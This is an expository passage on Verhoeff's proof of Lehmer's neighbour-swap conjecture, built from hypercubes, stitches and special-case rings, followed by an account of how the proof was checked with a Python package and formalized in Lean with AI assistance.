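By Lemma 18, every signature of even length has a set of boundary swaps, no two of which share a word, that links all the hypercubes in a tree. The multiplicities don't have to be even, and those in the front can't all be, because the rightmost mixed domino takes one object from each of two colours and leaves an odd number of both.

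The lemma also counts stutters among the hypercubes. The fronts contain none, but the proof passes through shorter signatures that do. Each stutter restricts the linking further, because it is a hypercube with only one word, so it can have only one link and must be at the end of a branch. For (2,2), which has two stutters and one square, the links are 0011–0101 and 1100–1010.

The proof builds up the links one domino at a time. Words with a single domino form one hypercube and need no links. For a longer signature, the proof sorts the words into blocks by the contents of their last domino. Removing that domino leaves words of a shorter signature, which already have suitable links. The proof then appends the domino to both words of each link. It appends a mixed domino in only one of its two orders, because using the other order as well would connect the same two hypercubes again. The links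 now form a tree inside each block.

To connect the blocks, the proof adds bridges, which are swaps across the last boundary. These change the contents of the last domino and so lead from one block to another. The block whose last domino holds the two lowest-numbered colours is the centre, and every other block gets one bridge that leads to the centre directly or by way of one more block. In (4,2), this produces five links for six hypercubes, the three squares and the three stutters:

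| Link | Origin |
|---|---|
| 110000–101000 | The link 1100–1010 of (2,2), followed by 00 |
| 001100–010100 | The link 0011–0101 of (2,2), followed by 00 |
| 001001–010001 | The link 0010–0100 of (3,1), followed by 01 |
| 000011–000101 | Bridge from the words ending in 11 to those ending in a mixed domino |
| 100100–100010 | Bridge from the words ending in 00 to those ending in a mixed domino |

The ten words in the table are all different, as the lemma requires. (The ring for (4,2) itself doesn't use this table, because the fronts there have only four objects. Links for (4,2) become useful in building those of longer signatures.)

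The bridges need care because a bridge might touch a link that is already in place. If the bridge ends at a word whose last domino is mixed, we can usually prevent this by choosing the domino's order. Links between words whose fronts have the same colour just before that domino can use one order, while the bridge uses the other. This works because a boundary swap inside the front never moves the front's last object, so the two words of a link always have the same colour there and can use the same order.

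A double reads the same in both orders, so the device fails for words that end in a double. In (4,2), the block of words ending in 00 needs a bridge that swaps the first of those two 0s with a 1 just before it. The first four letters must therefore form a word of (2,2) that ends in 1, which can be 0011, 0101 or 1001. But 0011 and 0101 are already linked to each other, and a bridge from 001100 or 010100 would share an endpoint with that link. The bridge therefore starts at 100100.

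Verhoeff calls a word free if it lies on no link. Besides the ring, he proves that for every colour of the signature, at least one word ending in that colour is free. He uses this claim about shorter signatures to get the bridges for a longer one, so he must also show that the longer signature has a free word for every colour. He does this by going through a short list of cases. In (4,2), for example, 100001 and 000110 are free.

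The proof needs free words in one other place. With three or more colours, two bridges can arrive at the central block behind the same front, one for each order of the last domino. For example, the twelve words with one 0, one 1 and two 2s are the fronts of the dancers' words ending in 0 and 1. They form four hypercubes, and the links are 2210–2120, 2201–2021 and 1022–1202. The first two links are bridges to the words that begin with 22, and they occupy both 2210 and 2201, so changing the order of the last domino would not help. In a longer row, where such a front can have links of its own, the proof must use a free one.

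### Connecting the families

The links from Lemma 18 become rung stitches, which connect all the hypercubes inside each family. The families must still be connected to one another. The root is the family whose words end in a 0 and a 1, in either order, with no doubles behind them. Every other family gets a single stitch that leads towards the root.

If a family's words end in one or more doubles, the stitch breaks up the first of those doubles. Verhoeff calls this a descent stitch. In (4,2), a swap across the second boundary turns 01|01|00 into 01|00|10. In (2,2,2), the same swap turns 12|12|00 into 12|10|20. Both new words end in a mixed domino instead of a double. Each descent leaves one fewer double at the end, so repeated descents lead to a family whose words don't end in a double.

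A descent must start from a word in which the last two dominoes before the closing doubles both hold the family's two colours. Such a word always exists. Every colour occurs an even number of times and the closing doubles use an even number of each, so an even number of objects remains in each of the family's two colours. Neither number is zero, because the rightmost mixed domino contains both colours. At least two objects of each colour therefore remain, which is enough for two mixed dominoes, and the rest of the row can consist of doubles.

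Families without doubles at the end need a different stitch if their last domino holds a pair other than 0 and 1. This stitch uses a word with a double of a third colour just before the last domino, and swaps the two neighbours across the boundary between them. For words ending in 0 and 2, the example from (2,2,2) is 02|11|20, which becomes 02|12|10, a word in the root family. Verhoeff calls this a root stitch. With more colours, reaching the root can take two root stitches. For example, a family ending in 2 and 3 first leads to one ending in 0 and 2, and then to the root.

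The stitches together connect the hypercubes in a tree, as Lemma 8 requires. It remains to show that no two stitches remove the same step and that each hypercube has a ring containing every step to be removed from it.

The rung stitches remove different rungs because their links share no front. Besides the boundary swap, a descent stitch uses the domino just before the family's rightmost mixed domino, and a root stitch uses the first domino of the row. Neither kind removes rungs, because the rungs in the two hypercubes it connects belong to dominoes further to the right. By Lemma 20, each hypercube takes part in at most one descent or root stitch. Its ring therefore has to contain its rungs and at most one other step, and Lemma 17 provides such a ring. It doesn't matter how many rungs the stitches remove or which ones, because the ring contains them all.

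Verhoeff proves Lemma 20 by comparing skeletons. At the start of a descent, the rightmost mixed domino and the domino before it contain the same two colours. At the start of a root stitch, the domino before the rightmost mixed one is a double of a colour that the mixed one lacks. At the end of either kind of stitch, these two dominoes have exactly one colour in common. So no hypercube can be both the start of a stitch and the end of one, and the skeleton at the end determines which stitch led there.

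This last point depends on an easily overlooked rule. When a descent could exchange either of two colours with the double, it must exchange the one with the higher number. In (2,2,2), this choice arises for words that end in 0 and 2 followed by 11. Under the rule the 2 moves, and 02|02|11 becomes 02|01|21. If the 0 moved instead, 02|20|11 would become 02|21|01, which is in the same cube as 02|12|10, where the root stitch of the previous example arrives. The ring of this cube would then have to contain two prescribed steps, from 021210 to 201210 and from 022101 to 202101. Both steps swap the first domino, but with the last domino in opposite orders. No ring of the cube that contains all four rungs can contain both steps, so the general recipe would fail.

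Every condition of Lemma 8 is satisfied, so the stitches join the rings of all the hypercubes into a single ring. Therefore, if a signature has at least two colours and every multiplicity is even, the words that are not stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle (Theorem 19). With two colours, 0 and 1 are the only possible pair, so there are no root stitches, and the theorem gives a new proof of what Verhoeff showed in 2017.

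The argument builds the ring directly, without using rings of shorter signatures. It takes only the links from shorter signatures, and each link is a single swap, which is far easier to control than a ring. This part of the proof also doesn't rely on any ring found by computer. A program can follow the construction as it stands, because a fixed rule can settle any choice the proof leaves open, such as taking the first free word in numerical order.

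### The six dancers

The six dancers in three colours have the signature (2,2,2). Every word that is not a stutter has two or three mixed dominoes.

With two mixed dominoes, the third domino is a double. The double can have any of three colours and be in any of three places, and each mixed domino contains both of the other colours. That gives nine squares, with 36 words in total. With three mixed dominoes, the pairs are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2, in any of six orders. That gives six cubes, with 48 words in total. Together the squares and cubes contain the required 84 words.

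The 15 hypercubes belong to six families, and it takes 14 stitches to connect them:

| Last domino | Words | Hypercubes | Rung stitches | Stitch towards the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (root) | 24 | 2 squares, 2 cubes | 3 | None |
| 0 and 2 | 24 | 2 squares, 2 cubes | 3 | 021120 to 021210 |
| 1 and 2 | 24 | 2 squares, 2 cubes | 3 | 120021 to 120201 |
| 00 | 4 | 1 square | 0 | 121200 to 121020 |
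| 11 | 4 | 1 square | 0 | 020211 to 020121 |
| 22 | 4 | 1 square | 0 | 010122 to 010212 |

The last column shows one of the two boundary swaps in each stitch. The other is the same swap with the first domino reversed, for example from 211200 to 211020.

These six families contain the same words as the six rings in Verhoeff's 2017 cover. The short proof divides each group of 24 further, into two squares and two cubes, and the route through every piece can then be chosen.

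The 15 separate rings have 84 steps in all, one for each word. A stitch removes two steps and adds two, so the combined ring also has 84. Each of the six spurs adds two steps, so the closed walk has 84 + 12 = 96 steps.

IO+ printed a drawing of this walk, with the six detours marked by double lines and shading for the blocks into which Opus 5.5 divided the arrangements. IO+ calls the detours unavoidable in the caption. That is true of their number, because the surplus of six even words rules out a closed tour with fewer.

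## The remaining cases and the complete theorem

A row in which exactly one colour occurs an odd number of times has odd length, so its last object belongs to no domino. Stitching hypercubes together is not enough here, because some hypercubes contain no ring. In the signature (4,2,3), for example, the word 001122020 splits into 00|11|22|02 and a single 0 at the end. It has only one mixed domino, so its hypercube consists of just two words. Theorem 22 in Verhoeff's paper still gives a ring through the non-stutter words of every signature with at least three colours and exactly one odd multiplicity. The proof uses hypercubes for some of the words and an older theorem for the rest.

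### One familiar block and several unknown ones

The proof sorts the words by their last colour. The signature (4,2,3) has 1,260 words, of which 12 are stutters, so the ring must visit 1,248.

| Last object | Signature of the rest | Words to visit | Source of a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4,2,2) | 408 | All-even theorem |
| 0 | (3,2,3) | 560 | Stachowiak's theorem |
| 1 | (4,1,3) | 280 | Stachowiak's theorem |

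Every stutter ends in 2, because the single object at the end must have the colour with odd multiplicity. Removing that 2 leaves only even multiplicities, while removing a 0 or a 1 leaves two odd multiplicities, the case Stachowiak settled in 1992.

The only way to pass from one block to another is to swap the last two objects. To join two rings this way, one ring must contain a step that the swap turns into a step on the other, and Stachowiak's theorem doesn't specify which steps its rings contain. Unlike the long proof, which fixed the joining steps first, the short proof works with any rings through the 560 and 280 words and builds the ring of 408 to fit them.

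### Shifted stutters

A ring passes through every word of its block and uses two steps at each one. So even an unknown ring is easy to join at a word where almost any step would work.

The word 011002220 has this property. Within its block it has three neighbours, 101002220, 010102220 and 011020220. All three come from swaps among the first six places, which don't interfere with a swap of the last two. Whichever two steps the ring uses, each forms a square with a step in the block of words ending in 2. For the first neighbour, the square is

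011002220, 101002220, 101002202, 011002202.

Removing the final 2 from the last of these words gives 01100220, which Verhoeff calls a shifted stutter. Moving its first object to the end gives the stutter 11002200. In the shifted stutter, the equal pairs lie across the boundaries between dominoes, as in 01|10|02|20, so no boundary swap is possible.

For the block of words ending in 1, the shifted stutter is 10022001 and the joining word is 100220021. Three of this word's four neighbours in the block are suitable. The fourth, 100220201, comes from a swap that moves the 2 in the second-to-last place. The swap of the last two objects moves the same 2, so the two swaps form no square. The ring uses two steps at this word, and at most one of them can lead to the unsuitable neighbour, so the other allows a join.

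### Fitting the all-even ring to the others

Suppose the ring of 560 words uses the step from 011002220 to 101002220. The ring of 408 must then contain the matching step, which runs from 01100220 to 10100220 if we omit the final 2. All four dominoes of 01100220 are mixed, so this step lies in a hypercube of 16 words.

Hypercubes with four or more mixed dominoes can meet the extra requirement. Descent and root stitches, which connect the families, touch only hypercubes with at most three mixed dominoes, because all the other dominoes in their words are doubles. Each larger hypercube therefore loses only rungs, the steps that swap its rightmost mixed domino. Lemma 17 gives it a ring that contains every rung and one further step of our choice, and we choose the matching step. Replacing the old ring with this one leaves the rest of the construction intact, because the new ring contains every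 rung that the stitches remove.

The hypercube of 10022001 needs the same treatment. If both shifted stutters lay in one hypercube, its ring might have to contain two prescribed steps, and Lemma 17 allows only one. Verhoeff rules this out for words with at least three colours. In a word without possible boundary swaps, each domino begins with the colour that ended the previous one, so the skeleton and the first object determine the whole word. Starting with the other object of the first domino fails as soon as a third colour appears. For the skeleton of 01100220, that start would give 10|01. The next domino would then have to begin with a 1, but it holds a 0 and a 2. With two colours, the other start can succeed, as with 01100110 and 10011001, which share a hypercube.

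Two joins merge the three rings into one. The ring Verhoeff describes visits the 560 words ending in 0, then 236 of the words ending in 2, then the 280 ending in 1, and then the other 172 ending in 2. Adding a two-swap spur for each of the 12 stutters gives a closed walk of 1,248 + 24 = 1,272 swaps.

A decorated edition of the paper shows this walk as a braid across the top of every page. Blue, orange and green strands represent the colours 0, 1 and 2, and each crossing is one swap. The words ending in 2 have a checkerboard background that reverses at every boundary swap to show where the walk moves from one hypercube to the next. The other two blocks have plain tinted backgrounds. Small marks show the stutters and the four places where the walk changes blocks.

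### Signatures with too little room

The recipe needs shifted stutters with at least four mixed dominoes. The number of mixed dominoes equals the number of colour changes when we read the equal pairs in a circle. For 01100220 the circle is 0, 1, 0, 2, which has four changes. If at least four colours remain after we remove one object of the odd colour, there are always enough changes. If three colours remain, one of them must appear in two separate groups, which is possible if its multiplicity is at least 4.

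The signature (2,2,2) doesn't allow this, and it is what remains of (3,2,2) and (2,2,2,1) after that removal. Its shifted stutters, such as 011220, 122001 and 200112, lie in cubes. In the ring for the six dancers, descent or root stitches already use the free step in the cubes of 122001 and 200112.

Verhoeff therefore gives a different ring of 84 words. It starts with a path of 28 words from 001212 to 121020. Changing every 0 to 1, every 1 to 2 and every 2 to 0 in this path gives the next 28 words, and making the same change again gives the last 28. At each of the three shifted stutters, the ring contains both steps that a join could require. For example, it goes from 012120 to 011220 and then to 101220. It can therefore be joined to any rings in the other blocks.

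Signatures like (4,4,1) leave only two colours once the single object is removed. The shifted stutter 00011110 has only two mixed dominoes, so it lies in a square. The joining word, 000111120, has only two neighbours in its block, so the ring must use the steps to both. One of these steps is a swap that interferes with the last swap, but the other is suitable. The step matching the suitable one is a side of the square, and the square's only ring contains it. No stitch removes it, because every word on a stitch allows a boundary swap and a shifted stutter allows none.

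### A block without a ring

The signatures (2*j*,2,1) need their own construction. In (4,2,1), removing the last object from the words that end in 1 leaves the signature (4,1,1), which has no ring.

The positions of the 2 and the 1 determine each word of (4,1,1), so the 30 words fit into a grid whose rows give the position of the 2 and whose columns give the position of the 1. Swapping the 2 or the 1 with a neighbouring 0 leads to an adjacent cell, and swapping the 2 with the 1 when they are neighbours leads straight across the empty diagonal.

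| Place of the 2 | 1 in place 1 | 1 in place 2 | 1 in place 3 | 1 in place 4 | 1 in place 5 | 1 in place 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | – | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | – | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 26 | 11 | 14 | – | omitted | 18 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 13 | omitted | – | 19 |
| 6 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 | – |

The numbers mark a ring that omits two words. No ring can include all 30, by the same parity count that rules out a ring for (2,1,1). The triangle above the diagonal has three more words of one parity than of the other, so a ring through all 30 would have to cross the diagonal six times, but only five crossings exist.

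This obstacle is unusual. *Combinatorial Gray codes* (Mütze, 2022) surveys listings in which consecutive items differ by a small change, and finds that most of the interesting graphs in the field have a Hamiltonian path or cycle unless one of three simple obstacles prevents it: the graph is disconnected, it has dead ends, or its two classes of points differ too much in size. The graph of (2*k*,1,1) is connected, has no dead ends and has as many even words as odd ones, yet it has a Hamiltonian path but no Hamiltonian cycle.

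### Joining the special family

Verhoeff omits the neighbouring words 000210 and 000120 from (4,1,1), one cell beside the diagonal in each triangle. This reduces the surplus in each triangle to two, which requires four crossings. Four crossings remain, and the ring of 28 words in the grid uses all of them.

Stachowiak's construction contains a similar device. In *Source code for core.stachowiak*, part of Opperman's program, a ring for such signatures leaves out the two words at one end of the diagonal when the repeated colour occurs an even number of times. Verhoeff's pair is one place further in from the lower end. This difference matters because the words of this block all end in an extra 1, so the last word above the diagonal, 000021, becomes 0000211. No swap can take that word to another block, because its last two objects are equal.

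The rest of (4,2,1) consists of 60 words ending in 0, through which Stachowiak's theorem gives a ring, and 12 non-stutters ending in 2. Nothing is known about the ring of 60 beyond its existence. But three of its words, 0002110, 0001120 and 2000110, have only two neighbours in the block, so every ring must contain both steps at each of them. This is enough for all the joins:

| Step on the ring of 60 | Matching step | What the join adds |
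|---|---|---|
| 0002110 to 0001210 | 0002101 to 0001201 | The two omitted words |
| 0001120 to 0010120 | 0001102 to 0010102 | The ring of 12 |
| 2000110 to 2001010 | 2000101 to 2001001 | The ring of 28 |

The 12 words ending in 2 form a ring in the same way as the words of (4,2). There, 000110 has only two neighbours, so the ring must use both of its steps, including the matching one. The ring of 28 words contains the last matching step between numbers 4 and 3 in the grid. Together, the joins give a ring of 60 + 2 + 12 + 28 = 102 words. For larger *j*, the same joins work with more 0s in each word. Verhoeff left the final join implicit in his 2017 sketch for this family, and the new construction supplies it.

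The smallest member, (2,2,1), is too small for this method. Removing a final 0 or a final 1 leaves the signature (2,1,1) up to renaming, so two blocks lack a ring. Verhoeff therefore writes out a ring of all 28 non-stutters, which reads as follows from its last word back to its first:

00211, 02011, 20011, 20101, 21001, 12001, 12010, 10210, 01210, 01120, 10120, 11020, 11200, 12100, 21100, 21010, 20110, 02110, 02101, 01201, 10201, 10021, 10012, 10102, 01102, 01012, 01021, 00121.

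Each word is one swap from the next, and the last is one swap from the first. The proof depends on only two finite lists, this ring and the explicit ring of 84 words for (2,2,2).

### The complete theorem

Theorem 32 combines these results according to the number of odd multiplicities. If none are odd, the all-even theorem gives a ring through the non-stutter words. If exactly one is odd and there are at least three colours, Theorem 22 gives such a ring. If two or more are odd, the signature has no stutters, and Stachowiak's theorem gives a ring through all the words.

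The exceptions are the two families that the reformulated conjecture leaves out, which have a path but no ring. Attaching the stutters as spurs turns each ring or path into a Lehmer path. A row of a single colour has only one word and needs no swaps. Lehmer's conjecture therefore holds for every signature.

The argument isn't circular. The proof of Theorem 22 uses the all-even theorem for a row with one fewer object, and the proof of the all-even theorem doesn't use Theorem 22. Stachowiak's theorem is an outside result that relies on neither.

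### What the proof borrows

Verhoeff uses Stachowiak's theorem in three places. It supplies the rings for the blocks with two odd multiplicities in Theorem 22. It also supplies the ring of words ending in 0 in the special family, and it settles all signatures with two or more odd multiplicities. If the theorem were wrong, the all-even case would still be proved, but the proof of the other cases with three or more colours would have a gap, except for (2,2,1), which has an explicit ring.

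Mütze also records Stachowiak's result for at least two odd multiplicities and a more general theorem that helps explain it. If some ordered queues can be merged in an even number of ways, and a sequence of neighbour swaps runs through all of those ways, then such a sequence still exists after any further queues join. Two colours with odd multiplicities meet both conditions, because they form an even number of words and Eades, Hickey and Read found a path through those words in 1984. Any other colours can then join as further queues.

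Mütze states this result for listings in general, which need not close into rings, but the short proof needs rings for its blocks. Verhoeff finds these rings in Lemmas 6 and 11 of Stachowiak's paper and reports checking the lemmas' conditions against the printed text.

The other borrowed result is Verhoeff's own 2017 classification of two-colour signatures. Verhoeff says in his new paper that it serves to show that the list of exceptions is exact, and the rings of Theorem 32 don't depend on it. But Lehmer's original conjecture also covers signatures such as (3,2), where only a path exists, and the proof uses the 2017 result for those. For (2*k*,1,1), the path comes from the 2017 article or from Stachowiak's main theorem.

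Verhoeff lists a self-contained proof for signatures with exactly two odd multiplicities as future work. Theorem 22 takes rings from Stachowiak's theorem only for such signatures, so with this proof, the whole case that was open before 2026 would no longer depend on that theorem. The proof could not repeat the all-even argument unchanged, because these signatures can produce hypercubes of only two words, like that of 00112202. A self-contained proof for three or more odd multiplicities would then remove the dependence entirely. Verhoeff also wants a uniform account of the paths in the two exceptional families, and he plans to offer the stable parts of the formal proof to Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

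## How the proof was checked by program and in Lean

Verhoeff's project used a computer to check the short proof in two ways. A program followed the proof's steps to build a ring and tested the result, but this could check only one signature at a time. The project also wrote the argument itself in Lean, a formal language, so that a computer could check it for every signature.

### Building the rings without searching

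The recipe is in a Python package called nswap, which has about 5,400 lines. Given a signature, it builds the ring using the proof's construction. For (4,2,2), it divides the 408 words into 60 hypercubes, chooses the links between them, picks a suitable ring in each hypercube and makes the 59 stitches.

The nswap package builds rings from the recipe, without searching for them. A search program could find a ring for (2,2,2) even if the recipe were wrong, so finding one would not be evidence that the recipe works. For two colours, the tests block all access to search programs and confirm that nswap still produces its rings and paths.

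Another 3,800 lines contain the verifiers and tests. For each signature, a verifier lists the words, removes the stutters and works out from scratch which words are one swap apart. It then checks the ring from nswap: every remaining word must occur exactly once, each word must be one swap from the next, and the last must be one swap from the first. The check doesn't use hypercubes or stitches, so a mistake in the construction can't carry over into it.

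The verifiers also test the lemmas, which helps to locate errors. For example, if a program moved the wrong colour in a descent stitch, two stitches would reach the same cube in (2,2,2), and the verifier for Lemma 20 would fail at that cube.

### What the test runs covered

The main run tests the complete theorem. For each signature, the program counts the odd multiplicities, chooses the construction for that case and builds the ring.

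| Odd multiplicities | Signatures | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | Hypercubes and stitches |
| One | 40 | Blocks by last colour, or the special construction for (2*j*,2,1) |
| Two or more | 104 | Stachowiak's |

The 210 rings contain 531,918 words in total, and the whole run takes 4.1 seconds. The rows have up to 12 objects, or up to 16 for two colours, and no signature has more than 20,000 words. The largest graph, for signature (4,2,2,2), has 18,840 words, which is the signature's 18,900 words minus 60 stutters. The run also includes 81 signatures from the two exceptional families, for which the program correctly builds no ring.

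The figure of 210 seems to include repeats. Verhoeff counts 56 two-colour signatures with even multiplicities and at most 16 objects, but only 28 exist, even if (4,2) and (2,4) count as different. The total number of words also fits only if each of the 28 is counted twice. Removing the repeats would leave 182 different signatures and would not change the result for any of them.

Small tests are useful only if they cover the difficult parts of a proof. In the all-even case, the links between hypercubes can conflict only in rows of eight or more. With one odd multiplicity, the general recipe first applies to rows of nine, because every shorter row is covered by a special case. The main run includes rows longer than eight, and 16 of its 40 signatures with one odd multiplicity use the general recipe.

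Separate runs test the lemmas. The runs for the all-even case cover all 682 signatures of even length up to ten objects, counting different colour orders separately. Of these, 26 have at least two colours and only even multiplicities. The tests of the special family (2*j*,2,1) pass up to *j* = 6, a row of 15 objects. Another test, which builds no rings, confirms that each of the 778 signatures with two to eight colours and at most 16 objects falls under exactly one case of the proof or is a known exception.

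nswap separately tests Stachowiak's construction, which the proof borrows. It follows Stachowiak's lemmas one by one and tests the rings and paths they produce. It then runs the complete construction on 289 signatures with 1,575,778 words in total, including every order of three or four colours up to ten objects. For (2,1,1) and (4,1,1), where no ring should exist, an exhaustive search confirms that there is none. These tests take 274 seconds in total.

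These tests prove nothing about signatures they don't cover. Twenty dancers in five colours, four of each, have 305,540,235,000 arrangements, and the theorem covers longer rows too. A clash between two links might first occur in a row with too many arrangements for any computer to list. The AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote both nswap and its verifiers, so the same misreading of a definition could appear in both. This is unlikely because the definitions are simple, and the smallest cases can be compared with counts made by hand.

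### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, and a new proof can use any of them.

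A very small theorem shows the parts:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line is the statement, which is about two natural numbers, *a* and *b*. Its assumptions are that *a* is even, named `ha`, and that *b* is even, named `hb`. The conclusion, after the last single colon, is that *a* + *b* is even.

The `sorry` on the second line is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so an author can set out a long argument first and fill in the missing proofs later. Replacing `sorry` with `exact ha.add hb` completes this proof by applying a Mathlib theorem about sums of even numbers to the two assumptions.

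Much of Lean's code helps people and AI systems write proofs, for example by filling in routine steps. Mistakes in that code don't endanger the result, because the code has to produce a complete proof, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks. In Lean, every statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by confirming that it has the right type, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the example, the kernel confirms that `ha.add hb` has the type "*a* + *b* is even".

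Mathematics also needs axioms, which are starting points accepted without proof. A command in Lean lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. A `sorry` left anywhere in the argument would appear in this list as an extra axiom. Verhoeff reports that the list for his final theorem contains only the three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so one can replace the other anywhere.
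- `Quot.sound` concerns objects sorted into classes. If two objects are related in the way that defines the classes, they have the same class.
- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty. In Lean, it also leads to the usual rule that every statement is either true or false.

Mathlib uses all three axioms throughout. Lean can run a long calculation, such as going through a ring of 84 words, as compiled code outside the kernel. In the version Verhoeff used, this common shortcut would add an axiom expressing trust in the compiler. The list has no such axiom, so the kernel checked every calculation in the proof.

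### How Aristotle turns a written proof into Lean

Harmonic's AI system Aristotle wrote the Lean versions of the hypercube proof and of Stachowiak's construction. The paper *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the design the system used to solve five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system combines a language model, which is good at planning an argument, with Lean, which detects every faulty step.

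Aristotle first writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean. The first translation often contains errors, such as a function applied to the wrong kind of object. Lean reports these errors, and the model corrects them. The result is a skeleton of precise statements that still need proofs.

A search then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. The model proposes a next step, Lean carries it out, and the search continues with whatever remains to be proved. One step can leave several goals, as an induction for Lemma 17 would leave two: the case of the square, and going from one dimension to the next. Both must be proved for the step to succeed, so the search tries the harder-looking one first, to avoid wasting effort on the easier one if the harder one can't be proved. The search also tries to disprove goals,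 so that it can abandon a line that depends on a false one.

If some lemmas remain unproved, the plan may have been wrong or its steps too large, so Aristotle keeps the proved lemmas, revises the list and tries again. When a written proof already exists, as it did for Verhoeff's paper, the model can use it during the search.

Harmonic has since made the system easier to use on whole papers. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle SDK*, the documentation for version 2.0.0 of its software package, one command takes the LaTeX file from which a paper is typeset and returns Lean code, and another fills every `sorry` in an existing project. Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct* adds that Aristotle can edit files inside a Lean project. The company's current product page, *Aristotle*, is mostly about checking software and chip designs, but there too the AI proposes each step and Lean's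 kernel accepts or rejects it.

In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, Lean user Malcolm Sharpe (2026) found that Aristotle filled gaps in simple tasks faster than he did, though its proofs were "not very nice-looking". Verhoeff does not say how he ran Aristotle, how many attempts it needed or how much help it had.

Automatic translation of this kind became practical only in 2026, according to Hales. Writing the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, by hand took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. At that rate, the 37,700 lines of Verhoeff's project would have taken about one and a half work-years. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different systems, but it explains why formal proofs of new results used to be rare. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription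 to a leading AI model check a paper in Lean.

### Three layers and their assumptions

The Lean code for the short proof, far shorter than that for the long one, has three layers.

| Layer | Lines | What it proves | What it takes as an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube package | About 10,800 | The all-even theorem and Theorem 22 | Rings for signatures with exactly two odd multiplicities |
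| Stachowiak package | About 8,300 | Stachowiak's theorem | Paths for two colours with odd multiplicities |
| Bridges, preliminaries and supporting library | About 18,700 | The missing paths and the final theorem | Nothing further |

The rounded figures add up to slightly more than Verhoeff's total of about 37,700 lines. IO+ gives a total of around 35,000. The hypercube package, the part specific to the new idea, makes up less than a third of the code.

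The assumptions in the last column work like `ha` and `hb` in the small theorem. The hypercube package proves Theorem 22 given the rings with two odd multiplicities, just as `sum_even` proves its conclusion given that both numbers are even. This let Aristotle formalize the two arguments as separate packages.

The third layer supplies what is missing, in order. It first uses Verhoeff's 2017 method to prove that two colours with odd multiplicities always have a Hamiltonian path. Eades, Hickey and Read published this result in 1984. With these paths, the Stachowiak package proves its theorem without outside assumptions. That theorem provides the rings that the hypercube package needs, and the two packages together give the reformulated conjecture, which is named `reformulatedLehmer_of_cube` in the code.

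The paper relies on Stachowiak's 1992 article, which readers have to either trust or study. The Lean version removes that dependence because it contains all twelve of Stachowiak's lemmas and both corollaries. An error in any of those the proof uses would have stopped the final theorem from compiling.

The two packages also had to fit together. Programs often represent the same object in different ways. For example, a word might be a list of colours in one package and a rule that assigns a colour to each position in another. Lean treats these as different objects, even if a mathematician would not bother to distinguish them, and an error could easily go unnoticed if the match between them were assumed without proof. The bridges therefore prove that the two descriptions have the same words, stutters and swaps, and that a ring in one corresponds to a ring in the other.

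The final Lean theorem concerns rings without spurs, so the third layer also contains Verhoeff's step back to Lehmer's statement, for both rings and paths. This step needs a fact about stutters, and the layer contains a proof of a stronger version, that the number of swaps between any two stutters is a multiple of four.

### What a person still has to read

According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended. Someone has to compare the formal definitions with the mathematical ones.

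Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of how this can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. A careless Lean version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Then *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution, so the statement is false.

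People would soon notice that mistake, because no one could prove the false statement. A definition that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous. If the formal definition of a ring allowed it to visit words more than once, any connected graph would have such a ring, and the theorem would be almost worthless. If the definition of a stutter covered too many words, the ring could leave out words it ought to visit.

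Other results in the Lean code guard against both mistakes. One theorem states that signatures of the form (2*k*,1,1) have no Hamiltonian cycle. If rings could repeat words, these signatures would have one, and the proof would fail. Another result, the parity count, states that the surplus of even words equals the number of stutters. Counting extra words as stutters would break this equality.

These safeguards reduce what a reader has to check, but the reader must still confirm that the code correctly defines a signature, a word, a neighbour swap, a stutter and a Hamiltonian cycle, and that the two exceptional families are the right ones. The reader must also check the statement of the final theorem for assumptions, because the list of axioms doesn't include them. For example, if the rings with two odd multiplicities were still an assumption, they would appear only in the theorem's statement.

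Each package has a blueprint, a guide that links every mathematical statement to its counterpart in the code and records whether its proof is complete. The blueprint for the hypercube package follows the order of the paper. A blueprint is helpful because Lean code published with a paper does not always contain the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and the Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem.

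For Lehmer's problem, a reader has little to check, since the definitions concern finite rows and swaps of neighbours. The Xena Project contrasts such cases with Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader would have to check the definitions in around 5,600 lines just to know what that theorem states.

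### Rebuilding the result

Verhoeff distributes nswap with the arXiv submission, and the Lean code also accompanies the paper. nswap needs only Python 3.11 or later and its standard library, so anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat the tests in minutes. All the reported runs come from the project itself, and no one outside it appears to have published a rebuild of the Lean code.

Verhoeff's development should not be too large to compile, since it is more than 300 times smaller than Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Compiling that proof required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to the Xena Project's post.

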